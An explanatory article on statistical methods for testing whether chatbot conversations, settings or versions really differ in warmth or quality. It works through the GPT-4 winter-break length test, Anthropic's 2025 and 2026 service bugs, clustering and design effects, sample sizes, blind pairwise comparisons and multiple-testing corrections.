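Suppose that 20 conversations have five replies each and that every reply's warmth is an independent draw from the same distribution. The conversations then have no lasting differences. The rater scores the first reply correctly but moves each later score 30% of the way towards the first. If σ² is the true variance of a reply, the scores have these expected mean squares:

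- Within conversations: 0.7² × σ² = 0.49σ²
- Between conversations: 5 × (0.3² + 0.7²/5 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.7/5) × σ² = 1.36σ²

Their ratio is about 2.8, and the ICC is about 0.26. The earlier example with real differences between 20 conversations had an ICC of 0.17, so a fairly mild halo can produce larger apparent differences between conversations than the real ones in that example. The halo would also look exactly like a lasting effect of an early turn, because the scores of later replies do depend on the first reply, but only through the rater's judgment.

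### Language models as raters

Most of the large studies described so far use language models to score text, because human scoring is slow and expensive. A scoring model's bias is a problem when it affects one conversation more than the other. If the model scores every reply in both conversations a little too warmly, the error cancels when they are compared.

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) reported in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* that models often infer connections the evidence doesn't support. They gave three tasks to nine models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2, and to 100 people per task.

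In one task, the respondent reads 39 statements about the behaviour of two animal communities and then chooses a teammate from one of them. The larger community has 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 good and 4 bad, so the proportions are identical. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, compared with an average of 15% for the nine models and 12% for GPT-5.2.

Preferring the larger community isn't clearly a mistake, because more evidence allows more confidence. If every rate of good behaviour is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the true rate is 19/28 (67.9%) for the larger community and 10/15 (66.7%) for the smaller one. In a more informative control experiment, the larger community had 16 good acts and 8 bad ones, which made it slightly worse than the smaller one, but GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller one only 31% of the time. When the two communities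 had equal numbers of statements and equal proportions, it chose the smaller one's counterpart 41% of the time.

Another task asked how strongly two events were connected, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the evidence was ambiguous. People's ratings averaged 4.3, the models' 5.4 and GPT-5.2's 6.2. The models' ratings did change with the evidence. For example, GPT-5.2's average fell to 2.6 when the order of events argued against a connection. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced their average rating from 24% above people's to 11% above.

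Mai and colleagues didn't ask the models to rate conversations. By analogy, though, a model that reads two whole chats might call the longer one warmer because it contains more warm replies, even if the proportion of warm replies is the same in both. A model asked whether a chat has a distinct personality may also say yes too often.

### The case for questionnaires

Some researchers think questionnaires can work if the prompts are controlled. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) set out a method for giving models an established personality test and checking whether the scores are reliable and valid. It also used 104 adjectives to instruct models to show a trait at nine levels. According to Tosato and colleagues, the paper showed that models' scores can be as reliable as people's, but only with particular prompts. Meyer and colleagues reply that such reliability figures need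 rechecking against the balance of the items.

Questionnaires can detect a large difference that a researcher has deliberately created. When Yu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be high or low in extraversion, its average scores were 52.5 and 20.9. In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained small additions to two small models on real people's answers. The resulting simulated population reproduced the five-factor pattern of human personality fairly well on items left out of the training, about twice as well as models given only a persona description. Both results concern characters that the models were made to imitate, so they are less informative about whether a questionnaire can detect a slight, unplanned difference between two ordinary chats.

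A different kind of test may be better at separating real differences between models from effects of the test. Kriegmair and Wulff removed each model's general tendency to rate words high or low. A model's remaining unusual ratings on one quality, such as morality, were then easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on other qualities than from those of other models. So individual differences between models can be measured once that bias is removed. Nobody seems to have tried this with two instances of one model.

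### A fairer test

To compare the warmth of two instances, a researcher can design the test so that the most likely errors cancel out:

- **Balance the items.** Agreement should indicate warmth in half the statements and coldness in the other half. If there are fixed options, the warm one should be A as often as B. Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing the answer scale for half the items might work too, but they haven't tested it. For yes-or-no questions, a researcher can estimate a model's leaning from an input with no content and correct for it.
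- **Vary the wording and order.** Both instances should get the same set of versions, each in a separate branch so that answers to one version can't influence the next.
- **Score replies singly and blind.** The rater should see replies from both conversations in a mixed order, without knowing which is which. Each reply needs the user's message beside it, since "Done." may be curt after a confession and perfectly polite after a request to fix a comma. Leaving out the earlier replies prevents a halo.
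- **Compare behaviour with self-report.** The researcher can send both instances the same ordinary requests and check whether the one that describes itself as warmer also writes warmer replies.

These precautions don't remove the effect of the earlier conversation, and they shouldn't, because it may be why the instances differ. The ordinary requests should therefore cover several topics, including some that neither chat has touched on. If the questionnaire shows a difference and the replies don't, the user should rely on the replies, because they are what she will get when she asks for help with her next letter.

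## When users say a chatbot has changed, how can the claim be checked?

The most direct check is to run the same prompt many times with and without the suspected cause. A developer did this in December 2023, when users suspected that the date was making GPT-4 lazy. Users who complained about Claude in 2025 and 2026 could not vary the causes as easily, because they were in Anthropic's own software. Finding them required working out which conversations went wrong and when.

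### The winter-break test

After OpenAI's developer event on November 6, 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 was writing shorter code or refusing to finish tasks. Some guessed that the model had learned from its training data that people work less in December. This was possible, because a system prompt often includes the current date.

The developer Rob Lynch sent GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 477 times with each of two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December. According to his post, which Willison reproduced on his blog, the completions averaged 4,298 characters with the May prompt and 4,086 with the December prompt (t-test, p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷).

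The tiny p-value shows that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the effect was large. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. This p-value corresponds to a ratio t of about 5.2, and with n completions in each group, the difference in standard deviations is

d = t × √(2/n) = 5.2 × √(2/477) = 0.34

The gap of 212 characters was therefore about a third of a standard deviation, which makes the standard deviation about 630 characters. If the lengths roughly follow a bell curve, a random December completion would be shorter than a random May one 59% of the time, a difference nobody could notice from a few requests.

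A 5% cut in length also explains little about refusals to finish tasks, and the complaints had started in November. OpenAI acknowledged them without giving a cause. "This certainly isn't intentional," the company wrote, as quoted in Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*

### Was the failed replication large enough?

Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, could not reproduce Lynch's result. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* gives the figures for a first attempt, with 80 completions for each month and a p-value of about 0.089. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, but 80 completions are too few to settle the question. If the true gap is 212 characters and the standard deviation is 630, a test at the 5% level would perform as follows:

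| Completions for each month | Smallest gap that counts as significant | Chance of missing the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 197 characters | 44% |
| 120 | 160 characters | 26% |
| 240 | 113 characters | 4% |
| 477 | 80 characters | under 0.1% |

With 80 completions per month, the test would miss a real effect of this size nearly half the time. Finding no difference with 240 per month would be strong evidence against such an effect, but the evidence would be much weaker if the 240 were the total, with 120 per month.

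The first attempt's result may even have been consistent with Lynch's. If the December completions were again shorter and the lengths varied as much as his, a p-value of 0.089 implies a gap of about 170 characters. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −27 to 367, which includes both zero and Lynch's gap of 212.

But Lynch's figure may be too high, since people are more likely to post and share a striking result. If the true gap were half as large, a test with even 240 completions for each month would fail to detect it slightly more than half the time.

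Arawjo also said Lynch's test was invalid because the lengths didn't follow a normal distribution. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he found no significant difference when he used a test suited to such data.

Non-normal lengths are less of a problem for a t-test than the objection suggests. The test needs the averages to be roughly normal, and averages of 477 completions usually are, even if the individual lengths are not. Any skew that the two groups share also tends to cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The usual alternative, a rank test, checks something slightly different, which is whether a random December completion tends to be shorter than a random May one. It might therefore miss a gap in averages that came from a few extremely long May completions, which a t-test could detect.

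The design is a bigger problem, because Lynch used one task and compared only two months. If every month shifted the length by some arbitrary amount unrelated to holidays, December would still come out below May half the time. To support the winter-break idea, he would have needed all twelve months and several tasks, with the runs in random order so that a change on OpenAI's servers couldn't affect one month more than another.

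### What later tests of the date found

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) showed in *The Date You Didn't Set* that a date in the system prompt can change a model's output even when the date has nothing to do with the question. They tested six open models on four benchmarks at temperature zero. When they repeated a run with the same date, every answer was identical, so any difference in answers between runs with different dates came from the date.

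Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of the answers switched between correct and incorrect, but overall accuracy changed by only about two percentage points because most of the switches cancelled out. Individual answers changed in length by 5 to 27% on average, depending on the model. These changes could go in either direction, so they don't imply that answers were shorter overall on one date than on the other.

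In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern over the year by giving nine models the same questions with dates throughout 2024. On multiple-choice questions, the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. This measure could easily miss a slump confined to December, but a strong slump shared by all the models should have made their accuracies rise and fall together. Instead, two models' accuracies moved in the same direction on a given date only 51% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

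They also tested GPT-5.1 over one week in December 2025, when OpenAI's servers supplied the real date. Accuracy on one set of questions varied by up to 4% between days, but two runs on the same day always gave identical scores.

These results make it more plausible that Lynch's two prompts really did produce responses of different lengths. They also make a winter break a less likely explanation, because the date seems to affect each model and task in a different, arbitrary way. Neither study repeated his length comparison or tested GPT-4 Turbo.

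When a user compares two chats held a day apart, the change of date alone could alter some answers. Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date by one day changed a median of 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the batch size did.

### Faults that stuck to a conversation

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude reported that its answers had become worse. By late August, according to the news site The Decoder, developers were sharing examples widely, and some suspected that Anthropic was holding the models back or had quietly changed them. Anthropic found three separate faults in the systems that run the models, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes:

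- **Wrong servers.** Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for a different length of context. In the worst hour, on August 31, this affected 16% of the model's requests.
- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting caused errors while some servers were generating tokens. It affected Opus 4 and 4.1 from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
- **Poor choice of tokens.** An error in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, disrupted the step that picks out the most likely next tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

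The first fault could have a lasting effect on the model's apparent personality in a conversation. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, pointed out that routing was "sticky", so a session that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

Suppose that 16% of requests go to the wrong server and that each conversation has 20 replies. If every request is routed independently, 97% of conversations get at least one affected reply, but fewer than one in 2,000 get ten or more. If routing is completely sticky, 16% of conversations get 20 affected replies and the rest get none. The overall rate is the same in both cases, but with sticky routing some users get a consistently bad instance while others see nothing wrong.

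This makes the test of starting again harder to interpret. A new conversation would have an 84% chance of reaching the right server, so the problem would usually disappear, and the user might wrongly blame an unlucky first reply instead of the server. Copying the old conversation into a new chat would help to separate the two explanations, because the early reply would still be in the text and could go on affecting the answers, but the new chat would probably reach a different server.

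Anthropic's own tests missed the problem at first. On his blog, Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Because the three faults had different symptoms and affected different models, the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

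A user's report can be good evidence that a chatbot has changed even when it is poor evidence of why. In this case, the users were right that something had changed, but Anthropic denied their main theories about the cause, stating that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

### Sessions that became forgetful after a break

A similar dispute began in March 2026 over Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and edits software. On April 23, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes in its products:

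| Change | Dates in effect | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Those that used the default |
| Old reasoning deleted repeatedly because of a bug | March 26 to April 10 | Those resumed after more than an hour idle |
| Instruction to write less added to the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | Those running with the new prompt |

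The second change is the most relevant to instances with different characters. Claude normally receives its earlier reasoning along with the rest of the conversation, so it can see why it made an edit. To save time and money, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared.

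Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had started, and it became forgetful and repetitive for the rest of the session. Two sessions with the same weights and visible messages could behave differently because one user had taken a long break. The difference began mid-conversation, but it persisted and had a systematic cause. Starting a new session would have removed it until the next long break.

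Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but wrote that they were "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback at first". Its staff also couldn't reproduce the problems. Many employees used a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug. Engineers needed more than a week of investigation to find and confirm its cause.

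Users were angry about the delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said the company had "gaslit" them. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but said that "a month to get this out is crummy".

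The dates partly support both sides. Of the three changes, only the lower reasoning effort was in effect before March 26, and Anthropic had announced it inside the product, so early complaints could have come from a known change and ordinary bad luck. But Anthropic had fixed the bug by April 10 and didn't publish its full explanation for another 13 days. Some users were still complaining after all three fixes, so either something else was wrong or they were now noticing ordinary mistakes more.

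Outside measurements didn't settle how bad the decline was. Kennedy said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Veracode's figures hardly differ, and they compare models, while the faults were in the product around the models. Nolan nevertheless presents both findings as signs of a decline.

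### How the causes came to light

A shared trigger makes a fault much easier to detect. Suppose users resume 10% of sessions after a long break, and a bug raises the share of bad sessions among these from 10% to 30%. Across all sessions, the share rises only from 10% to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a company would need to rate about 3,800 sessions from before the change and 3,800 from after it. If it compared resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones, about 60 of each would be enough.

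These numbers are invented, but they show how a serious problem for a few users can look like normal variation in the total. Knowing which comparison to make is difficult. In the case of the bug, some users also reported a second symptom, reaching their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because deleting the reasoning forced its servers to reprocess text that they would otherwise have stored.

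The date of a bad session can rule out some causes. The bug can't explain a forgetful session on March 20, and the instruction to write less can't explain one on April 12. In the 2025 case, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one fault from August 5 to September 4 and notes that its impact grew from August 29, which fits the wave of complaints in late August. A match in dates is weaker evidence when someone looks for it afterwards, because companies change their products so often that almost any bad week will follow an update.

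**Reproducible examples** let engineers repeat a failure and change one thing at a time. Anthropic credited detailed reports from users in both cases, and in 2026 it thanked people who had posted "specific, reproducible examples". Engineers can run such tests on a saved session that goes wrong whenever someone leaves it for an hour, but not on a complaint that Claude has become stupid.

Anthropic found the harmful instruction through **ablation**, which means removing one part of a system to see what changes. The instruction told Claude to use no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

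A single drop among many evaluations could be a false alarm, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely. Removing the instruction was a sensible precaution because restoring the old prompt had little downside.

A user's own workaround is weaker evidence. InfoQ (2026) describes a user who blamed several instructions, including one to be "short and concise", and whose output improved after a workaround. InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But people usually look for a workaround when results are at their worst, so the next results would often be better anyway, through regression to the mean. Switching the workaround on and off several times would be more convincing.

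### Watching a service from day to day

Measurements that begin before anyone complains avoid some of these problems. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days, from September 13 to October 12, 2026. He used the ordinary chat windows and started a new temporary chat each time. The difference between the two runs on the same day measures how much answers vary when the prompt is identical.

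Two same-day scores for the same presidential action differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points on a scale from −5 to +5. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Vasilyev attributes this increase mainly to the order of the questions, which he changed each day. After that, most of the chatbots drifted very little. Without the same-day repeats, he could have mistaken ordinary variation for a change in the model.

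He also found three changes that left little or no trace in the chat window:

- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its answers changed on exactly those days.
- Mistral's chat interface changed in the middle of the month, and its answers were different from then on.
- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral scores.

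A run of unusual scores could be chance, but chance is a poor explanation when the reported cutoff, which is separate from the scores, changes on the same days. Vasilyev measured political judgements rather than manner, but the same design would work for warmth.

Another approach avoids almost all sampling noise by recording the probabilities a model assigns to the next token instead of the token it happens to draw. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services for developers over more than four months. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. They counted a change only if the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The method is sensitive enough to detect changes that no reader would notice, so a positive result doesn't show that a user's complaint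 was right.

Users also suspect that chatbots get worse at busy times. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no overall decline, but about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages followed daily and weekly cycles.

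The share is much smaller for a single answer. The listed cycles have a combined variance of about 0.0014, while single scores have a variance of 0.26², or 0.068, so the cycles account for only about 2% of the variance a user would see from one answer to the next. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest server load as a possible cause of the cycles, but they had no measurements of it from OpenAI.

### Measured personality changes between versions

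Most of these measurements concern accuracy or opinions. *Feedback Forensics*, the source of the earlier comparison of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, measures manner directly. The researchers gave each model 500 prompts and paired its answers with GPT-4o's. Another model then judged which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, such as enthusiasm. The score for a trait is

strength = (2 × share of verdicts for the model − 1) × share of pairs with a verdict

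It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the model shows the trait about as much as GPT-4o does.

The largest change the researchers report is between two April 2025 versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the public release and an experimental version on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. Some users had noticed that the two seemed different. The experimental version was no longer available, but Chatbot Arena had published the experimental version's answers, so the researchers sent the same prompts to the public version and compared the two sets of answers.

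The experimental version scored 0.97 for wordiness, 0.95 for enthusiasm and −0.37 for formal language relative to the public version. A score of 0.95 means that at least 97.5% of the verdicts on enthusiasm rated it the more enthusiastic of the two. A user could recognise a difference this large from one or two pairs of answers.

Recent versions of ChatGPT differ much less, by the average of 0.26 given earlier. If ties aren't allowed, a model that scores this much higher than GPT-4o on a trait would win 63% of the comparisons and lose 37%. So someone who compared one old answer with one new one would see the opposite of the real change more than a third of the time.

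## How should a user or researcher test a suspected difference?

A user can send the same message in many fresh conversations, with and without the setting she suspects, and judge the replies without knowing which is which. A researcher can do the same on a larger scale, but has to allow for replies from the same conversation tending to be alike. Ten or twenty conversations can reveal a very large difference but will usually miss a moderate one.

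### A test for a user

The user with the warm morning chat and the curt afternoon chat can check whether her settings made the difference:

1. **Write down the trait.** She needs a rule that someone else could apply, such as "the reply acknowledges how I feel before it gives advice". She should also decide how many chats to run, because stopping as soon as the results look convincing makes false alarms more likely.
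2. **Turn off everything personal.** This includes memory, custom instructions and style settings.
3. **Send the same opening message in several fresh conversations.** She should paste it in, not retype it, and use the same model each time.
4. **Restore one suspected cause at a time.** Each cause needs its own set of fresh chats. She should alternate chats with and without it, so that a change in the service during the test affects both groups.

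The two original replies don't count as evidence, because she picked them out for being unusual.

The choice of message affects whether a difference shows. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT personality doesn't necessarily affect writing the user requests, such as an email draft or a résumé. Testing with "Write me a cover letter" could therefore miss a difference that would show in replies to "I have to write a cover letter and I'm dreading it. Where should I start?" In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) had a similar problem with models told to play characters with political views. Some of their questions gave the models little occasion to express a view, which made the characters look inconsistent.

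The private modes of the main chat services don't all remove the same things, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and Google's *Use Gemini Apps*:

| Service | Mode | What it leaves out | What to check separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Temporary chat, set to "Unpersonalized" before the first message | Memory, custom instructions, plugins | Personality, warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, which should all be on Default |
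| Claude | Incognito chat | Memory | Custom styles and personal preferences, which Claude can still read |
| Gemini | Temporary chat | Personalised responses, connected apps | The selected model, since subscribers who reach a limit can continue on the smaller Flash-Lite |

To test memory in ChatGPT, she can use temporary chats set to "Personalized". These draw on existing memories but don't create new ones, so the test chats can't influence one another. She should copy the replies into a document rather than save the chats, because saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one that memory can use. In Claude, incognito chats never use memory, so she would have to use ordinary chats and switch memory off in half of them before the first message.

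If no setting makes a difference, the two original chats may still differ because of something that happened early on. A user can check by sending both chats the same new messages. In Gemini, she can edit a prompt and get a new response, so she can try several test messages at the same point in a chat.

### Sorting replies blind

A user who knows which replies came from the "warm" setting will probably find them warmer. To prevent this, a friend can take ten replies from each setting, remove anything that gives away the source, and make ten pairs with one reply from each setting. The friend tosses a coin to decide which reply in each pair goes on the left. The user picks the warmer reply in every pair, and after she has finished, the two of them count how often she picked the setting she had predicted.

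If she is only guessing, all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of right and wrong across her ten picks are equally likely. Of these, 45 have eight right, 10 have nine and 1 has ten. Her chance of getting eight or more right is therefore 56/1,024, or 0.055, and her chance of getting nine or more is 11/1,024, or 0.011, so she needs at least nine to meet the usual 5% threshold.

Requiring nine right out of ten pairs is demanding. Someone who can pick the right reply 80% of the time will score nine or more in only 38% of tests. With 20 pairs, she needs 15 right, which she will get about 80% of the time, compared with 2.1% for someone guessing.

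If every reply comes from a different fresh chat, a high score suggests that the setting caused the difference. If all the replies come from the two original chats, a high score shows that those chats differ but doesn't explain why.

### Counting conversations instead of replies

Suppose a researcher compares conversations with memory on and off and scores five replies in each. Replies from one conversation share its early turns and the chance effects of those turns, so five of them provide less information than five replies from separate conversations.

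To calculate how much less, let σ² be the variance of a single reply and m the number of replies per conversation. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is also the correlation between any two replies in the same conversation. The variance of a conversation's average then includes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

Var(average) = [mσ² + m(m − 1) × ICC × σ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

If the replies were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/m. Correlation between replies multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, a factor called the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys.

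With five replies per conversation and the ICC of 0.17 from the earlier worked example, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.17 = 1.68. A hundred replies from 20 conversations therefore give about as much information as 100/1.68 ≈ 60 independent replies. Error bars that treat all 100 replies as independent should be √1.68 ≈ 1.3 times as wide.

Each reply added to a conversation helps less than the one before. However many replies a conversation has, it can't give more information than 1/ICC independent replies, which is about six in this example.

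Scoring the same replies again is an even worse substitute for new conversations. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that when a model judged the same item ten times, the ten ratings provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

### How much clustering matters in practice

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from Anthropic, calculated the standard error of a language model's average score with and without an allowance for clustering. The allowance raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test.

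In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt each of 99 programming problems five times. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, and the median intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.74. Treating each model's 495 attempts as independent made the error bars about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct error bars, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

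For someone interested only in those 99 problems, the same error bars were about twice as wide as they should have been, because differences in difficulty between problems were no longer a source of error. The same distinction applies to chats. If the user only wants to know whether her two existing conversations differ, she can find out by collecting more replies from each, but to learn whether memory makes chats warmer, she needs more chats.

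Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, studied 202 conversations between four people and various chatbots. He tested whether measures such as changes in meaning from one turn to the next were related to labels such as "manipulative". When he treated all turns as independent, 65 of 113 tests were significant after a correction for multiple testing. He then used a *bootstrap* on whole conversations. He drew 202 of them at random, allowing repeats, kept all the turns in each, and recalculated the correlation. After he repeated this 2,000 times, only 35 of the 65 results remained significant. One correlation of 0.186 across 11,395 turns had looked overwhelmingly significant, but its p-value rose to 0.059.

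Some of the 30 results that lost significance may still be true, since the stricter test has less power. One person supplied 79% of the turns. In three public collections of conversations between people, 52 of 53 significant results stayed significant under the same procedure. But the labels in those collections, such as whether an utterance was a question, hardly persisted from one utterance to the next. Warmth probably persists more, so a researcher should assume that clustering matters.

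Even a tiny ICC can matter if the groups are large. In one comparison in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the ICC was 0.0002, but with about 860 questions per subject it raised the required sample by 19%. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate clustered standard errors. If all conversations have the same number of scored replies, a researcher can instead average the scores within each conversation and analyse those averages.

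### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose each conversation gets one yes-or-no score for a trait, and all begin with the same message. A formula from Miller then simplifies to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where n is the number of conversations in each condition and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a rise from 30% to 50%, this is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04, or about 90.

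| Rate without the suspected cause | Rate with it | Conversations needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | about 350 |
| 30% | 50% | about 90 |
| 30% | 70% | about 21 |

With ten chats in each condition, the standard exact test would detect the rise from 30% to 50% only about 5% of the time. In about a quarter of such experiments, the trait would appear no more often with the cause than without it. Finding no difference with so few chats is therefore very weak evidence that none exists.

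Scoring several replies per conversation reduces the number of conversations needed but raises the number of replies. With five replies per conversation and an ICC of 0.17, the researcher needs 90 × 1.68, or about 150, replies from about 30 conversations in each condition.

A test needs far fewer conversations to detect a very large effect. When Pulipaka and colleagues told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, the share of conversations in which it gave in to the user fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. By the same formula, about seven conversations per condition would usually be enough to detect a change of that size, though the formula is only rough for samples this small.

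### Scoring and shuffling

The researcher should fix the scoring rule before she sees the results, or she may unconsciously choose one that favours her theory. Pulipaka and colleagues used a model to score replies to users who had shared a feeling. They told it to apply a "strip test", which checks whether the reply is still addressed to that user once the warm words are removed. This catches stock sympathy that could go to anyone. On new transcripts, the model's agreement with human labels was 0.66 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), similar to the 0.61 agreement between humans on an earlier set.

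A researcher can check her scoring model by having several people score a sample by written rules, without knowing where each text came from, and comparing their scores with the model's. Żatuchin recommends this method for brand sentiment. She should make the comparison separately for each condition, in case the model scores one of them too high.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a reply opens with either "Oh" or "Sure", and the chance of "Oh" is 49% under one system prompt and 51% under another. At temperature zero, the model would always choose "Sure" under the first prompt and "Oh" under the second, so a negligible difference of two percentage points would look like a difference of 100.

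The researcher can randomly assign each conversation to one of the two conditions, then run a permutation test on the difference in average warmth. She shuffles the condition labels among whole conversations, so all the replies in a conversation share a label, and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one in either direction.

The earlier test for streaks shuffled replies within a conversation because it was a test of their order, but doing that here would be a mistake. In one of his checks, Schessl counted how often a measure and a label were correlated within a conversation. There seemed to be 2.4 times as many correlations as chance would produce when he shuffled the labels turn by turn, but 1.2 times as many when he kept the labels in sequence and only shifted their position.

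Shuffling whole conversations also shows when there are too few of them. With three conversations per condition, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so a two-sided p-value can't be lower than 10%, however many replies each conversation contains.

### Testing many traits at once

A researcher who doesn't know which trait might differ may test many. *Feedback Forensics*, for example, covered 40. If none of 40 traits really differs, testing each at the 5% level will still produce two false findings on average (40 × 0.05).

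The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 40 traits, each would need a p-value below 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but detecting a rise from 30% to 50% would take about 190 conversations per condition instead of 90.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false findings among those the researcher reports. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth one with k × 0.05/40, and accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its limit. Suppose the four smallest are 0.0004, 0.0021, 0.0036 and 0.012, and the rest are much larger. The limits are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375 and 0.005, so she accepts three findings, while Bonferroni would accept one. The p-values must already allow for clustering, since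 neither method corrects for error bars that are too narrow.

Choosing a few main questions in advance is often better than testing dozens and correcting for all of them. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading information, named two main comparisons, applied the Bonferroni correction to those, and labelled everything else exploratory.

### Confirming the result on new runs

A researcher should confirm an exploratory finding in new conversations. They should first write down the trait, the direction of the difference and the scoring rule, and then test only that prediction.

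Schessl had set aside 36 conversations for this purpose. Of the 35 findings that had survived resampling in the other conversations, ten were significant again in the new ones, compared with two of the 21 that had been significant only when he treated turns as independent. He decided how to prepare the data after seeing the first results from the new conversations, so the test wasn't completely clean. Of the 35 findings, 32 pointed in the same direction as before, and 36 conversations may have been too few for more of them to reach significance, so the low rates don't mean that most of the findings were false.

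New runs of the same setup confirm a result only for that setup. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) treats each run of a model as a participant and resamples whole runs, but draws broader conclusions only from repeating the experiment with other models and wordings. Someone who finds that memory makes ChatGPT warmer in conversations about cover letters should try other topics before concluding that memory makes it warmer in general.

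### Reading the results

A diagnosis combines the results of restarting conversations and continuing them. Branching can also show when a difference began.

| Result | Likely explanation | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh chats per setting show no significant difference | Noise, a lasting random difference or a systematic cause | Nearly everything, except that a very large effect of the setting is unlikely |
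| In a large test, conversations differ no more than their replies would by chance | Sampling noise | Whether there is a smaller difference, or one in a trait nobody scored |
| Neighbouring replies are alike, but the likeness fades within a few replies | Noise with a short-lived mood | Whether the model's earlier replies or the user's messages caused the mood |
| With identical settings, conversations differ and stay different when they get the same new messages, but restarting doesn't reliably bring back the same character | Lasting random difference | Which early reply started it, and whether a hidden cause, such as the server, varied between chats |
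| The difference appears in fresh chats when a setting is on and disappears when it is off | Systematic cause | Which part of the setting matters, and whether it has the same effect on other topics and models |
| Fresh chats differ between two dates or accounts, although all visible settings match | Systematic cause outside the user's control | Whether it was the model version, the hidden system prompt or a fault in the service |
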